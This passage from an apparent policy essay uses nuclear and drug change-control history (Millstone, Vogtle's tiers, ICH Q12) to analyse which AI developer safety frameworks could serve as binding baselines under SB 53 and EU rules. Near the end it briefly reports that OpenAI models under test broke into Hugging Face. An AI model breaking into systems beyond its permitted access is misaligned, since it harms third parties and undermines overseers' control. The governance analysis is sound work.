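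NRC staff had missed the conflict too. In a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman dated 30 November 1995, the NRC's chairman wrote that regional staff had known about the full-core offloads but not that they conflicted with the normal case in the FSAR. The company had described the practice to NRC staff at a meeting in 1988. The NRC had both the FSAR and the facts about the plant, but apparently nobody had compared them.

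The NRC cited the company for starting early but not for routinely unloading the full core. The words "abnormal" and "emergency" could suggest that the company would rarely unload the full core, but the agency decided that they were not a specific commitment to limit how often the company did so. The agency could enforce the 250 hours because anyone could measure whether the company had waited that long.

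Full-core offloads were common elsewhere, and the NRC thought they could make refueling safer. Its survey of the country's 110 plants found 15, at nine sites, that may have departed from their license commitments by unloading the full core. The utilities revised their license documents, which were the baseline, to match the practice, or promised to do so before the next refueling.

### What the NRC found at other plants

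The owner of Millstone traced the problem to three causes, according to *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997), which the NRC's acting executive director for operations wrote for the commissioners. The FSAR contained errors and omissions, staff did not fully understand how the licensing documents related to the design documents, and the company's procedure for maintaining the FSAR would not have kept it accurate even if followed precisely.

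In its 1999 notice, the NRC put more weight on the people, blaming a "deficient safety culture" and careless disregard of requirements. Both explanations may be right, but the faulty procedure matters more for designing change control. A company can replace careless managers, as this one did, and still produce an inaccurate report if careful employees follow a bad procedure.

Plants other than Millstone had the same problem. Thompson reported that the FSARs and other major licensing documents at a number of plants contained many discrepancies, and that both licensees and the NRC had difficulty retrieving licensing information. He also reported that neither the industry nor the NRC had applied the 1980 rule in a way that brought all new design bases into the updates. Commissioner Dicus (1997) wrote in *Notation Vote Response Sheet* that "for reasons that remain unclear to me" the NRC had failed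 to implement its own rule.

The owner kept all three Millstone units shut for about two years, and in December 1997 the NRC fined it $2.1 million for other violations, including failing to keep the plant in the configuration specified in its license documents. When the agency cited the early offloads in 1999, it added no fine, partly because it saw them as further examples of the same underlying problems. Unit 1 closed permanently. The engineering firm Sargent & Lundy independently checked Unit 3 before it restarted. The firm examined the design and licensing bases of 15 of the plant's 88 most important systems in detail, the critical design characteristics of 22 systems needed in accidents, and 11 procedures for making changes (NRC, 1998).

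The NRC also wrote to every power plant licensee to ask how it kept its plant consistent with its design bases. The agency told inspectors to read the relevant parts of the FSAR before each inspection and check them against the plant's practices. It also began special design inspections, budgeting $4.5 million for 12 of them in both 1997 and 1998.

Later in 1997, NRC staff (1997) proposed new guidance on updating safety reports and the rewrite of 50.59 that the agency completed in 1999. The updating guidance endorsed an industry guideline "without exception", according to *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.181* (1999), a letter from the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The agency and the industry therefore settled what an updated FSAR should contain only after almost two decades and a scandal.

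### Recovering the reasons behind a design

Even an accurate description may not be enough. The engineer with the replacement pump could not tell why the plant needed 100 litres a second, and many utilities found the same gap in their own records. Incidents at a few operating plants and a series of NRC inspections had exposed weak design records at older plants, according to *Design basis reconstitution for an effective design control program*. Utilities responded with design-basis reconstitution, in which engineers search for the reasons behind a plant's design, or work them out again.

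The engineers first collect the surviving specifications, calculations and correspondence for a system. From these they compile what the system must do, the values it needs in order to do so, and the calculations behind those values. They then compare the result with the plant as it stands, a step the NRC stressed in its 1990 comments on the industry's guidelines. Whatever they can't find or reconcile becomes an open item that someone has to resolve.

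For the cooling pump, the engineers would look for the heat load of 3.8 megawatts and the calculation that turns it into a minimum flow of 91 litres a second. If only the calculation is missing, they can repeat it in an afternoon. If the heat load is missing too, they may have to analyze the whole cooling system again. They could instead treat the recorded 100 litres a second as the minimum without recovering the reason for it. That takes almost no work now, but every slightly weaker pump will then need a full review, even though the plant could safely run with many of them.

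The NRC surveyed six utilities and a reactor vendor for *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* and found no clear consensus on what a design-basis document should include, which supporting documents were the minimum, or what to do about missing ones. It also noted that the industry's guidelines emphasized gathering existing information rather than redoing missing analyses. Gathering alone costs less and shows engineers which analyses are missing, but it doesn't give them the results of those analyses.

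Not all the problems found in such searches mattered for safety. An NRC study rated 410 design-basis problems for safety significance and left another 102 unrated because they concerned fires or earthquakes, which its source of risk estimates did not adequately cover. The IAEA attributes the loss of a design basis mainly to poor configuration control and warns that reconstituting one can be costly and slow. Contractors at Department of Energy sites have the same problem with inherited assumptions. EFCOG, an association of those contractors, published a template for reviews in which engineers trace such assumptions back to the actual calculations and check that the calculations still apply.

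### What a reviewer sees during screening

This history contains three kinds of failure. A plant may have no baseline for some equipment, its baseline may no longer match the plant, or nobody may be able to find the reasons behind the baseline. These failures need different remedies, and a reviewer who screens changes is more likely to notice some than others.

If the baseline is missing, a change can pass because there is nothing for it to contradict. Section 50.59 covers only the plant and procedures described in the FSAR. Over the years, licensees had modified their plants in response to new requirements without always adding the modifications to the report. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) pointed out that later changes to that equipment could therefore escape the rule. A licensee could also create such a gap on purpose. If it deleted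 a valve from the FSAR as an unnecessary detail, it could later replace the valve without an evaluation. NRC staff took the position that licensees could not remove material from the report unless the plant or its procedures had changed.

A mismatch between the baseline and the actual plant is harder to notice than a missing baseline, because the screening still produces a definite answer. Suppose a pool's cooling system can remove 10 megawatts of heat. The safety report lists the heat load as 7 megawatts, but early offloading has raised it to 9. The company proposes new storage racks that would add 2 megawatts. Using the report, the reviewer calculates a new load of 9 megawatts and finds the change acceptable, but the actual load would be 11, more than the system can remove. Her arithmetic is correct, and nothing in her file gives her a reason to measure the actual load.

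NRC staff dealt with known mismatches by limiting how long they could last. A licensee that finds equipment in worse condition than the FSAR describes must correct it promptly. If it lets the first suitable opportunity pass, Thompson wrote, the delay is "in essence a de facto change", which the licensee must evaluate like any other change. If the licensee adopts a temporary workaround, it must compare the workaround with the condition described in the FSAR, not with the degraded equipment, because otherwise the degraded condition could become the new baseline.

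When the reasons are lost, the reviewer at least knows that she can't properly assess a change. She can see that a proposal shortens the waiting time from 150 hours to 140, but without the heat calculation she can't judge whether the ten hours matter. She can ask someone to redo the analysis, refuse the change, or guess. This failure probably causes the most visible delay. Millstone's problem was a mismatch, and the fact that a mismatch causes no delay may help explain why it lasted from 1974 until the 1990s.

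### The Department of Energy's interim basis

The Department of Energy (DOE) had many kinds of nuclear facilities, and the quality of their safety documentation varied widely. When DOE introduced stricter requirements for safety analysis reports, it could not expect every contractor to have a new report ready at once. DOE (1994) issued a standard, DOE-STD-3011, on how to manage the upgrade and on what basis to operate in the meantime. The interim document, called a Basis for Interim Operation (BIO), was used until a full report was ready, and DOE did not expect it to meet all the new requirements at that stage.

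DOE replaced this arrangement when it turned its requirements into a binding rule. Contractors at existing facilities that had an adequate safety basis had until April 2001 to ask DOE to approve it. If DOE had not approved it by that October, the contractor had to submit a new one. A BIO remained an acceptable form of safety analysis, but it now had to satisfy the rule in full, according to DOE's *Guidance for Preparation of Basis for Interim Operation (BIO) Documents* (2002).

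Under the 2002 standard, a BIO must contain:

- the facility's hazard category and a description of the facility and the work planned there;
- a systematic list of its hazards;
- an evaluation of normal, abnormal and accident conditions, including earthquakes and other natural events where relevant;
- the controls that protect workers, the public and the environment;
- the safety management programs that the facility needs, such as one to prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction.

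The contractor must also write a separate document with binding operating limits.

A BIO has the same parts as a full analysis but takes less work. DOE allows it for facilities with a limited remaining life and for those that contractors are deactivating, or only monitoring and maintaining before or after deactivation. A facility counts as having a limited life if it has an approved plan to stop operating within five years. Deactivation should take months or at most a few years. DOE reasons that such a short period does not justify the time and cost of a full analysis.

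Contractors start from whatever analyses and design records they can retrieve with reasonable effort, and add to them where the records are outdated, unverifiable or missing. The new analysis can be mostly qualitative, provided it is thorough. Under the standard, contractors who can't obtain enough information should consider conservative measures to compensate and should explain why these are sufficient.

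Suppose nobody can find the calculation showing how much solvent a ventilated room can safely hold. A contractor might set a limit of 200 litres in the BIO and record that any plausible ventilation system could handle that amount. A later proposal to store 250 litres clearly departs from the BIO, so reviewers can screen it. But they may refuse it even if the room could safely hold 800 litres, because the contractor chose a tighter limit to make up for the missing calculation.

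By 2002 DOE had found that many early BIOs relied on decades-old "bounding" accidents, severe cases that analysts use to stand for all lesser ones. Those BIOs did not consider the work people were doing in the building, which mattered for the workers' safety. DOE told contractors with such documents to upgrade them or apply for an exemption.

DOE also acknowledged that a facility awaiting deactivation might stay in that condition for many years beyond the intended "short" period. The longer it stays, the more likely it is to experience an earthquake or flood, so analysts have to give such events more attention. The successor standard, issued 22 years after the original, still lets contractors prepare a safety analysis for interim operations (DOE, 2016).

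Full analyses also become outdated. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at DOE's defense sites, asked DOE for its plans to move facilities from a 1994 safety analysis standard to the 2014 version. The Board argued in *Implementation of Department of Energy Standard 3009-2014* that the move could reveal a need for additional safety controls.

### Does change control need an approved basis?

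The BIO suggests that change control doesn't require a complete, modern safety analysis. DOE's *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* requires a procedure for finding unreviewed safety questions at every facility in DOE's three hazard categories, and it doesn't exempt facilities with a BIO. Reviewers at those facilities can compare a change with a list of analyzed accidents and approved controls, even if the analysis behind the list is cruder. Because DOE approves a BIO, this is consistent with the view that a regulator can't control changes until it has approved a safety basis.

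The reactor history weakens the strong view further. For years, plants screened changes against FSARs that contained errors and gaps, yet in 1997 Thompson judged that 50.59 had preserved safety margins where licensees applied it properly. NRC staff had concerns about only a small subset of the situations that licensees evaluated. This is evidence that an imperfect baseline can support change control. But it is weak evidence about the changes that licensees never evaluated, either because the FSAR did not describe the equipment or because, as at Millstone, nobody treated the practice as a change.

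A regulator can also restrict the work while a better safety basis is being prepared. At Area G, a waste site at Los Alamos National Laboratory, DOE's contractor planned a limited set of tasks, such as retrieving and venting waste containers, while it waited for a new safety basis. The Board's staff considered safety there adequate in the meantime, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB wants DOE, N3B to fix safety concerns*. An AI developer without a full safety analysis might likewise start from a provisional one with tight limits.

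A regulator with no accepted basis could still examine every change from the beginning. But it could not let a company make some changes without asking, because neither could tell which changes the regulator's earlier judgment already covered.

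## Which parts of an approved document should bind?

After accepting a document, a regulator has to decide which parts the company may change without approval. If the only binding statement about the cooling pump in the earlier example were that the plant has one, the company could install a pump too weak to provide enough cooling. If every word were binding, the company would need approval to correct the spelling of the manufacturer's name. The rules for certified reactor designs and an international guideline on drug manufacturing are both attempts to draw a line between these extremes.

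### The three tiers of a certified reactor design

The NRC added Part 52 to its regulations in 1989 as an alternative to the older process, in which a company got a construction permit first and an operating license later. Under Part 52, the agency can certify a standard reactor design by writing it into a rule. A company can then apply for a combined license to build and run a plant of that design. The NRC wanted to settle safety questions early and to make plants safer and more reliable through standardization, according to its *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007).

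Westinghouse's AP1000 is one of the certified designs. Its rule, which FindLaw reproduces, incorporates a design control document that sorts information into Tier 1, Tier 2 and a special part of Tier 2 called Tier 2* ("tier two star"). A licensee must comply with all of it, but the requirements for departing from it differ by tier.

| | What it contains | What a licensee needs to depart from it |
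|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | General design descriptions, the most important assumptions about the site and connecting systems, and the tests and acceptance criteria for the finished plant | An exemption, which the NRC will refuse if the change would significantly reduce safety |
| Tier 2 | The detailed design, and supporting information on how to show that the plant meets Tier 1 | No prior approval, unless the change affects Tier 1, Tier 2* or the technical specifications, or meets criteria like the eight in 50.59 |
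| Tier 2* | Marked passages of Tier 2 on subjects such as fuel design and structural standards | A license amendment, however small the change |

Tier 1 comes entirely from Tier 2 but can be more general, as the NRC (1999) explained when it certified the AP600, a predecessor of the AP1000. For example, Tier 1 might require a system to remove a certain amount of heat, while Tier 2 gives the size of each pipe. A licensee that follows Tier 2 meets Tier 1, but it may also meet Tier 1 in another way. Tier 1 prevails if the two conflict.

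The NRC also omitted the probabilistic risk assessment's detailed calculations from the AP600 document, because plants didn't need to conform to them. But it included administrative controls for some backup equipment that wasn't classified as safety-related. The backups mattered more because the AP600 relies on passive safety systems, and the agency was still somewhat uncertain how well those would perform. It wrote the controls into the rule so that it could enforce them.

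Certification restricts the regulator too. Under the AP1000 rule, the NRC can't order a licensee to modify the certified design except through the rule's change procedures.

### How Tier 2* grew

When the NRC certified its first design in 1997, many of the codes, standards and design processes that a company could use to meet the acceptance criteria were only in Tier 2. The NRC created Tier 2* because it didn't want companies to change this important information without approval, according to its *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* for a later change at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Tier 2* also made some improvements easier than Tier 1 would have. Companies replace reactor fuel routinely and its design evolves, so the AP1000's designers put fuel information in Tier 2*, where a change needs an amendment, rather than in Tier 1, where it would need an exemption.

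The nuclear industry objected that the Tier 2* category was unnecessary and too complex. According to Austgen's slides for the Nuclear Energy Institute, *Tier 2* (2014), the industry eventually accepted the category on the understanding that it would cover only three or four areas. Austgen blamed its later spread to design details on a lack of guidance and criteria.

By the time of the AP1000, the rule listed 24 topics, including the maximum burnup of the fuel (how much energy the plant may extract from it), the type of reactor coolant pump, and the direction a crane must face when parked. Sixteen of these, including the dimensions of the main reactor buildings, revert to ordinary Tier 2 once the plant first reaches full power.

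### The amendments at Vogtle

Southern Nuclear built two AP1000 reactors, Vogtle Units 3 and 4, under this system. The NRC's own review of the project, *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), reports that the agency had completed work on 195 license amendment requests for the two reactors by 9 August 2023. Of these, 104 included an exemption from Tier 1.

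Many requests involved complex engineering, so the total doesn't measure wasted effort. But some of the changes could hardly have affected safety. One entire document was Tier 2*, so Southern Nuclear needed a license amendment even to edit its bibliography. In *Tier 1 Editorial and Consistency Changes* (2016), the NRC gave notice of an exemption and a license amendment for those changes.

In another case, Southern Nuclear was altering Tier 2 information and had to make related changes to Tier 1, the technical specifications and an appendix to the license. The NRC (2019) described the changes as "editorial in nature to promote consistency within the licensing basis". Because the tiers repeat some of the same information, a correction in one place can create an inconsistency in another.

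A binding requirement can also be important in general but unnecessary in a particular situation. After workers loaded fuel into Unit 3, they found leaks and vibrations in its pipes. The technical specifications required the company to change the plant's operating mode before making repairs, and changing modes would have caused delays and extra testing. They were written for a core that had already run at full power, but Unit 3's core had not yet started a chain reaction and was much less hazardous. The company needed urgent amendments in January and February 2023 to make the repairs without changing modes. For Unit 4, it obtained advance approval for specifications suited to a reactor that hadn't started.

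Some amendments reduced the amount of binding text. Unit 3's license originally contained 875 sets of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria that Southern Nuclear had to complete before operating the plant. The company used amendments to delete some and combine others, leaving 398.

The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 in 2016. Timeliness improved after NRC managers set targets in 2017, and the agency later developed a faster process for simple requests. Under a separate procedure, a licensee could start a construction change before the NRC finished its review if the agency did not object. The licensee had to undo the change if the NRC later refused the amendment.

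Nist and Lopez-Santiago concluded that the NRC's work had not unnecessarily delayed construction. This is the agency's judgment of its own performance, but the NRC approved most amendments by the date the company requested. The main drawback of the trivial amendments was probably the time that engineers and reviewers spent on them.

### Replacing a label with criteria

In December 2017 Southern Nuclear asked the NRC to stop requiring approval for every change to Tier 2* information at Vogtle. For each of the 24 topics, the company considered whether a change could matter as much as a change to Tier 1, and whether other rules would catch it. It proposed new criteria for 15 topics and argued that the existing Tier 2 criteria were enough for eight. The NRC had already moved the remaining topic, fire areas, into Tier 2.

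The NRC agreed to the resulting license condition. Southern Nuclear must first check a proposed change against nine criteria and seek approval if the change meets any of them. If it meets none, the company applies the ordinary Tier 2 test, which may still lead to an amendment. The company must keep a written evaluation and send the agency a summary.

The new criteria are much more specific than the old label. The company needs approval to switch to a different type of reactor coolant pump or to make any change to the fuel's maximum burnup, but not to correct a bibliography. It also needs approval for any change that increases the ratio of load to strength in a critical part of the structure. For example, if a critical wall can bear 100 units of load and the design puts 80 on it, raising the load to 82 increases the ratio from 0.80 to 0.82 and requires approval, even though the wall is still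 strong enough.

The NRC's specialists reviewed each topic separately. They had to decide what counted as an editorial change to the fuel information. Southern Nuclear had suggested that changes were immaterial if they didn't alter the "meaning or substance" of the text. When the reviewers found this unclear, the company referred them to an industry guideline on updating safety reports. The staff also dealt with a formal internal objection related to the request. The agency limited its conclusions to Vogtle's two units because it had assessed the safety significance of the information only for them.

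For future designs, NRC staff recommended using Tier 2* only for information important enough to belong in Tier 1, and only where a licensee needs the more flexible change process. World Nuclear News' *NEI calls for reform to design certification process* (2017) reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to abolish Tier 2* entirely, which it said added burdens without any safety benefit. The NRC disagreed about the benefit. Its staff thought some Tier 2* information served its purpose, and they still required prior approval for the most important changes.

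### Established conditions in drug manufacturing

Drug regulators have a similar problem with manufacturing details. Under 21 CFR 314.70, a company has to report changes to the conditions in its approved application, but it can be hard to tell which details of the production process count as conditions.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers from several regions, addressed this question in its 2019 guideline, ICH Q12. The guideline defines established conditions as the legally binding information needed to assure a product's quality. Other parts of the application, such as the company's process development studies, are supporting information. Regulators use this information to judge the established conditions, but the company generally doesn't have to report changes to it.

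A company that wants an explicit list proposes the list itself. For each step of the process, it assesses which settings, materials and test results could affect quality. It includes a setting if it can't reasonably rule out an effect, then assesses how risky a change to that setting would be. It gives the regulator its reasons for each choice and a proposed reporting category:

- For a high-risk change, the company needs approval before making it.
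- For a moderate- or low-risk change, the company notifies the regulator, and the timing and detail depend on the risk and on regional rules.
- If the detail isn't an established condition, the company evaluates and records the change in its own quality system, where inspectors can check it.

The regulator reviews the list and can reject the company's reasoning. Once it agrees, the company records the established conditions and their reporting categories in a single document and keeps it current. A company that doesn't propose a list follows the ordinary regional rules.

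The list can be shorter if the company understands its process better. A company with little evidence about which settings matter should bind most of them. Once experiments show which settings affect the product, the company can bind only those. If it can also measure the result of a step reliably, it may be able to bind mainly the result.

### The mixing step

Suppose a company makes tablets from a mixture of a drug powder, a filler, and a lubricant that stops the tablets from sticking to the press. If the drug is mixed unevenly, some tablets will contain too much and others too little. In the approved process, the mixer turns 20 times a minute for 15 minutes, or 300 turns in all.

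The company could designate the speed and time as established conditions. Alternatively, it could measure the drug content throughout the powder with a sensor and set a binding limit on how much the content varies. One measure of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent. A powder that averages 10 milligrams of drug per sample, with a standard deviation of 0.4 milligrams, has a variation of 4 per cent and so meets the limit.

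The table shows how each choice would treat four later events, considering only this step.

| Later event | Speed and time bind | Measured result binds |
|---|---|---|
| The company mixes at 25 turns a minute for 12 minutes, and the variation is 3 per cent | It must report the change | It can make the change without a report |
| A new batch of powder clumps, and the variation rises to 8 per cent | The settings still match, so nothing is flagged | The batch fails |
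| The company raises the permitted variation to 7 per cent | It has no binding limit to change | It must report the change |
| The company mixes for 60 minutes, which lowers the variation to 2 per cent but spreads the lubricant too thoroughly | It must report the change | The batch passes |

In the first case, the fixed settings trigger a report of a harmless change. In the second, the measured result reveals a real problem that the fixed settings miss. But the last case shows the danger of relying on one result. Too much mixing can coat the drug particles with lubricant. The drug is still evenly distributed, but the tablets dissolve too slowly in the body, and patients may not absorb the drug as expected. A test of the finished tablets might detect this, but a sensor that measures only drug content would not.

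ICH Q12 allows for this problem. The company should also bind some of the settings if the outcome depends on how the company reaches it and tests during the process can't fully define that outcome. Here it could bind the measured variation and a maximum mixing time. It would then be free to make the first change but would have to report the last.

### Binding what the safety argument relies on

Both regimes support the principle that the regulator should bind the parts of a document that the safety argument relies on and label the rest as supporting information. The argument for the AP1000 relies on the fuel's maximum burnup but not on the format of a bibliography. The argument for the tablets relies on how evenly the drug is distributed and how quickly it dissolves, so the mixer's speed matters only through its effect on those results.

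Without the labels, readers may disagree about which words are commitments. At Millstone, the NRC had to decide years later whether calling a full-core offload "abnormal" committed the company to doing it rarely, a question that a label would have settled in advance.

A company should still screen changes to supporting information. Tier 2 details can affect safety, so the licensee has to check changes to them against criteria like those in 50.59.

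The principle works only if someone knows what the safety argument relies on. The company in the mixing example must know what the lubricant does to choose the right conditions. At Vogtle, Southern Nuclear and the NRC's specialists needed a topic-by-topic analysis to narrow the approval requirement, even though they had a detailed design that the agency had already reviewed. The developer of an AI safety framework would probably have less information to work with.

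It is easier to notice when too much of a document is binding than when too little is. If too much is binding, the company has to file trivial requests and will complain about them, whereas if too little is, it can make a harmful change without filing anything. The amendments at Vogtle are therefore good evidence that Tier 2* was too broad, but weak evidence that Tier 1 and the remaining criteria cover everything they should.

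When nobody is sure whether a detail matters, the regulator can bind it at first and release it later. The NRC does this with the Tier 2* topics whose restrictions expire at full power, and ICH Q12 lets a drug company propose binding fewer details as it learns more about its process. In the meantime, companies go through some unnecessary reviews.

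## Which document could be the baseline for an AI developer's safety rules?

Anyone deciding which parts of an AI developer's safety rules should be binding must first know which document contains the rules. Large developers often have more than one. They may have a voluntarily adopted policy, a document written to comply with the law, and a fuller framework supplied to the European Union's AI Office. None of these is much like a reactor's FSAR, which limits what a reviewer can do with them.

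### How a framework differs from an FSAR

An FSAR covers one particular plant, whereas a framework mostly sets out how a developer will make decisions, including decisions about models it hasn't trained yet. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company could write such protocols before it had any models.

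Frameworks are closer to the operating limits in a reactor's technical specifications than to its final safety analysis report (FSAR). Both frameworks and operating limits pair conditions with actions. A specification might tell operators to shut down the reactor if a cooling pump has been out of service for three days, and a framework might tell a developer to add safeguards once a model can help novices make a known biological weapon. But an engineer who wants to extend the three days to five can consult the FSAR to see which accidents the plant needs the pump for. Frameworks generally contain no such analysis for someone who wants to raise a capability threshold.

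OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with new laws. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model, but the document doesn't include the estimates. A reader can find each threshold but can't work out how much more likely a disaster would become if OpenAI raised it.

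Reviewers also couldn't apply most of the NRC's eight criteria to a framework, because those criteria depend on previously evaluated accidents and malfunctions. OpenAI's document names the kinds of harm that concern the company, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, but it doesn't analyze any particular incident. A reviewer deciding whether a change more than minimally increased the likelihood of such an incident would have no earlier figure for comparison.

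A reviewer can still use a framework to check whether a developer has changed its rules and whether the new rules are weaker. If the developer deletes a required test, she can find the deletion by comparing the old and new versions. To judge whether the weaker rules are still safe enough, she needs an analysis from another document, such as the reports and safety cases that some developers write for individual models.

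### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of the law that covers frameworks, requires each of these companies to:

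- write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it;
- describe in it how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from using models internally;
- review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate;
- publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if it makes a material modification;
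- summarize how it applied the framework in a report that it publishes no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

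Nobody in California's government approves the content of a company's framework. The law requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds, but it doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for them. As a result, a company that makes firmer promises takes on more legal risk. A company that promises to test every model each month violates its framework if it skips a month, while one that promises to test models "as appropriate" probably doesn't.

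The 30 days run from the change, so a developer can act on a new framework before publishing it. Suppose a developer raises a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March, and publishes the new framework with its reasons on 31 March. On 10 March the public has only the old text, and the statute doesn't specify whether the developer must comply that day with the version on its website or the one it has adopted. An alert reader might notice a discrepancy in the report released with the model, but the developer has no duty to wait for anyone's reaction.

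SB 53 also leaves "material modification" undefined, and it doesn't require companies to mark changes or keep old versions online. The NRC's 1980 rule on updating FSARs did require marked changes. The NRC doesn't formally approve those updates either, but it reviewed the original FSAR, while a company's first framework under SB 53 gets no such review.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She says legislators in both states built on the companies' existing frameworks, and left the companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to check their own compliance. New York's law,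 like California's, therefore makes a framework legally binding without outside approval.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies that sign it a way to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for signatories that marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. A developer using the template defines risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimates when they may reach the higher tiers. The developer reassesses the framework at least once a year and updates it when a material change could make it inadequate or undermine the developer's adherence to it.

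This goes further than SB 53's annual review, which covers only the text. OpenAI commits to write and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it hasn't followed the Code. A rule like this might have exposed the early offloads at Millstone sooner.

The public may see less of a framework written for the EU than of one written for California. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of its framework under the Code. Outsiders can compare versions of the summary, but only the AI Office could compare versions of the full text. The Office doesn't approve that text before the company uses it. Gallagher says the Code, like the state laws, leaves the substance to companies, and OpenAI's procedure for updating its framework has no step where the company waits for the AI Office or a California agency.

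### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has had a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and reflect what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also has tiers for evaluating models and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

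The two documents differ in how they treat internal deployment, in which a company's own staff use a model, perhaps long before the public can. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the company's review before internal deployment and an appendix on how it monitors internal use. The policy also has rules on external review of these reports.

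The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized the compliance framework as the weaker document, saying that nothing in it binds Anthropic on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi's blog post on the dispute, lists this among several of Calvin's complaints about the company. A document written for SB 53 can lack such a rule because, although risk from internal use is one of the law's ten topics, the law only requires a company to describe how it approaches the topic. A company can do that without promising anything definite.

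Gallagher makes a broader version of the same criticism. She calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments are therefore in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no legal force. She expects an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably find no violation, because she thinks the company designed it to be easy to pass.

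Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing decisions that had been costly to the company, including supporting SB 53 and delaying a model called Mythos. There is also a reasonable argument for having two documents. If every sentence of a voluntary policy became enforceable, the company's lawyers would have a reason to make the policy vaguer. Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the enforceable document lets a company publish ambitious plans without risking a penalty each time it falls short.

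The drawback of this arrangement became clear in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped the company's central commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The change was clearly material, but SB 53's 30-day rule apparently didn't apply because the document that changed was the voluntary one. Anthropic voluntarily published the new version and its reasons, two months after praising SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

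### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement on 28 May 2026, when it published the Frontier Governance Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

The two documents have nearly identical thresholds for the most dangerous biological capabilities, but different consequences for reaching them. The table compares the rules and the harms each document is meant to prevent. The voluntary column is based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and METR's comparison of developers' frameworks.

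| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Highest biological threshold | "Critical": among other things, the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | "Tier 3": the same, in nearly the same words |
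| Before deployment | OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk | OpenAI must bring the risk within acceptable levels |
| During development | OpenAI must have safeguards in place | No specific safeguards for Tier 3; OpenAI may approve further development where the risk is acceptable |

The compliance document covers much smaller disasters, because OpenAI took its figures from the law, but it is weaker in other respects. It doesn't match particular safeguards to particular tiers, and its rule for models still in development mostly permits actions rather than requiring them.

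If OpenAI dropped the requirement for safeguards during the development of a Critical model, it would have to edit the Preparedness Framework but not the Frontier Governance Framework. A reviewer who checked only the Frontier Governance Framework would miss the change. OpenAI designates only that document as its framework under SB 53, though California's Attorney General might argue that the voluntary Preparedness Framework counts too, since OpenAI states that the two together describe its practices.

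The legal document can also change in effect while its text stays the same. It refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment, but doesn't specify a version. If OpenAI rewrites that appendix, the reference will lead to different rules. A configuration manager would have written "Appendix B of version 2, dated 15 April 2025", so that using a later appendix would require changing the reference first.

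OpenAI has a procedure for changing the Frontier Governance Framework. Several senior staff, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, can propose an update. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the document needs. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI titled this part "Update and approval process" but doesn't specify who approves an update. An inspector would probably object to that omission in a reactor licensee's procedure.

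### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

Two events in the summer of 2026 challenged OpenAI's voluntary framework. In July, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

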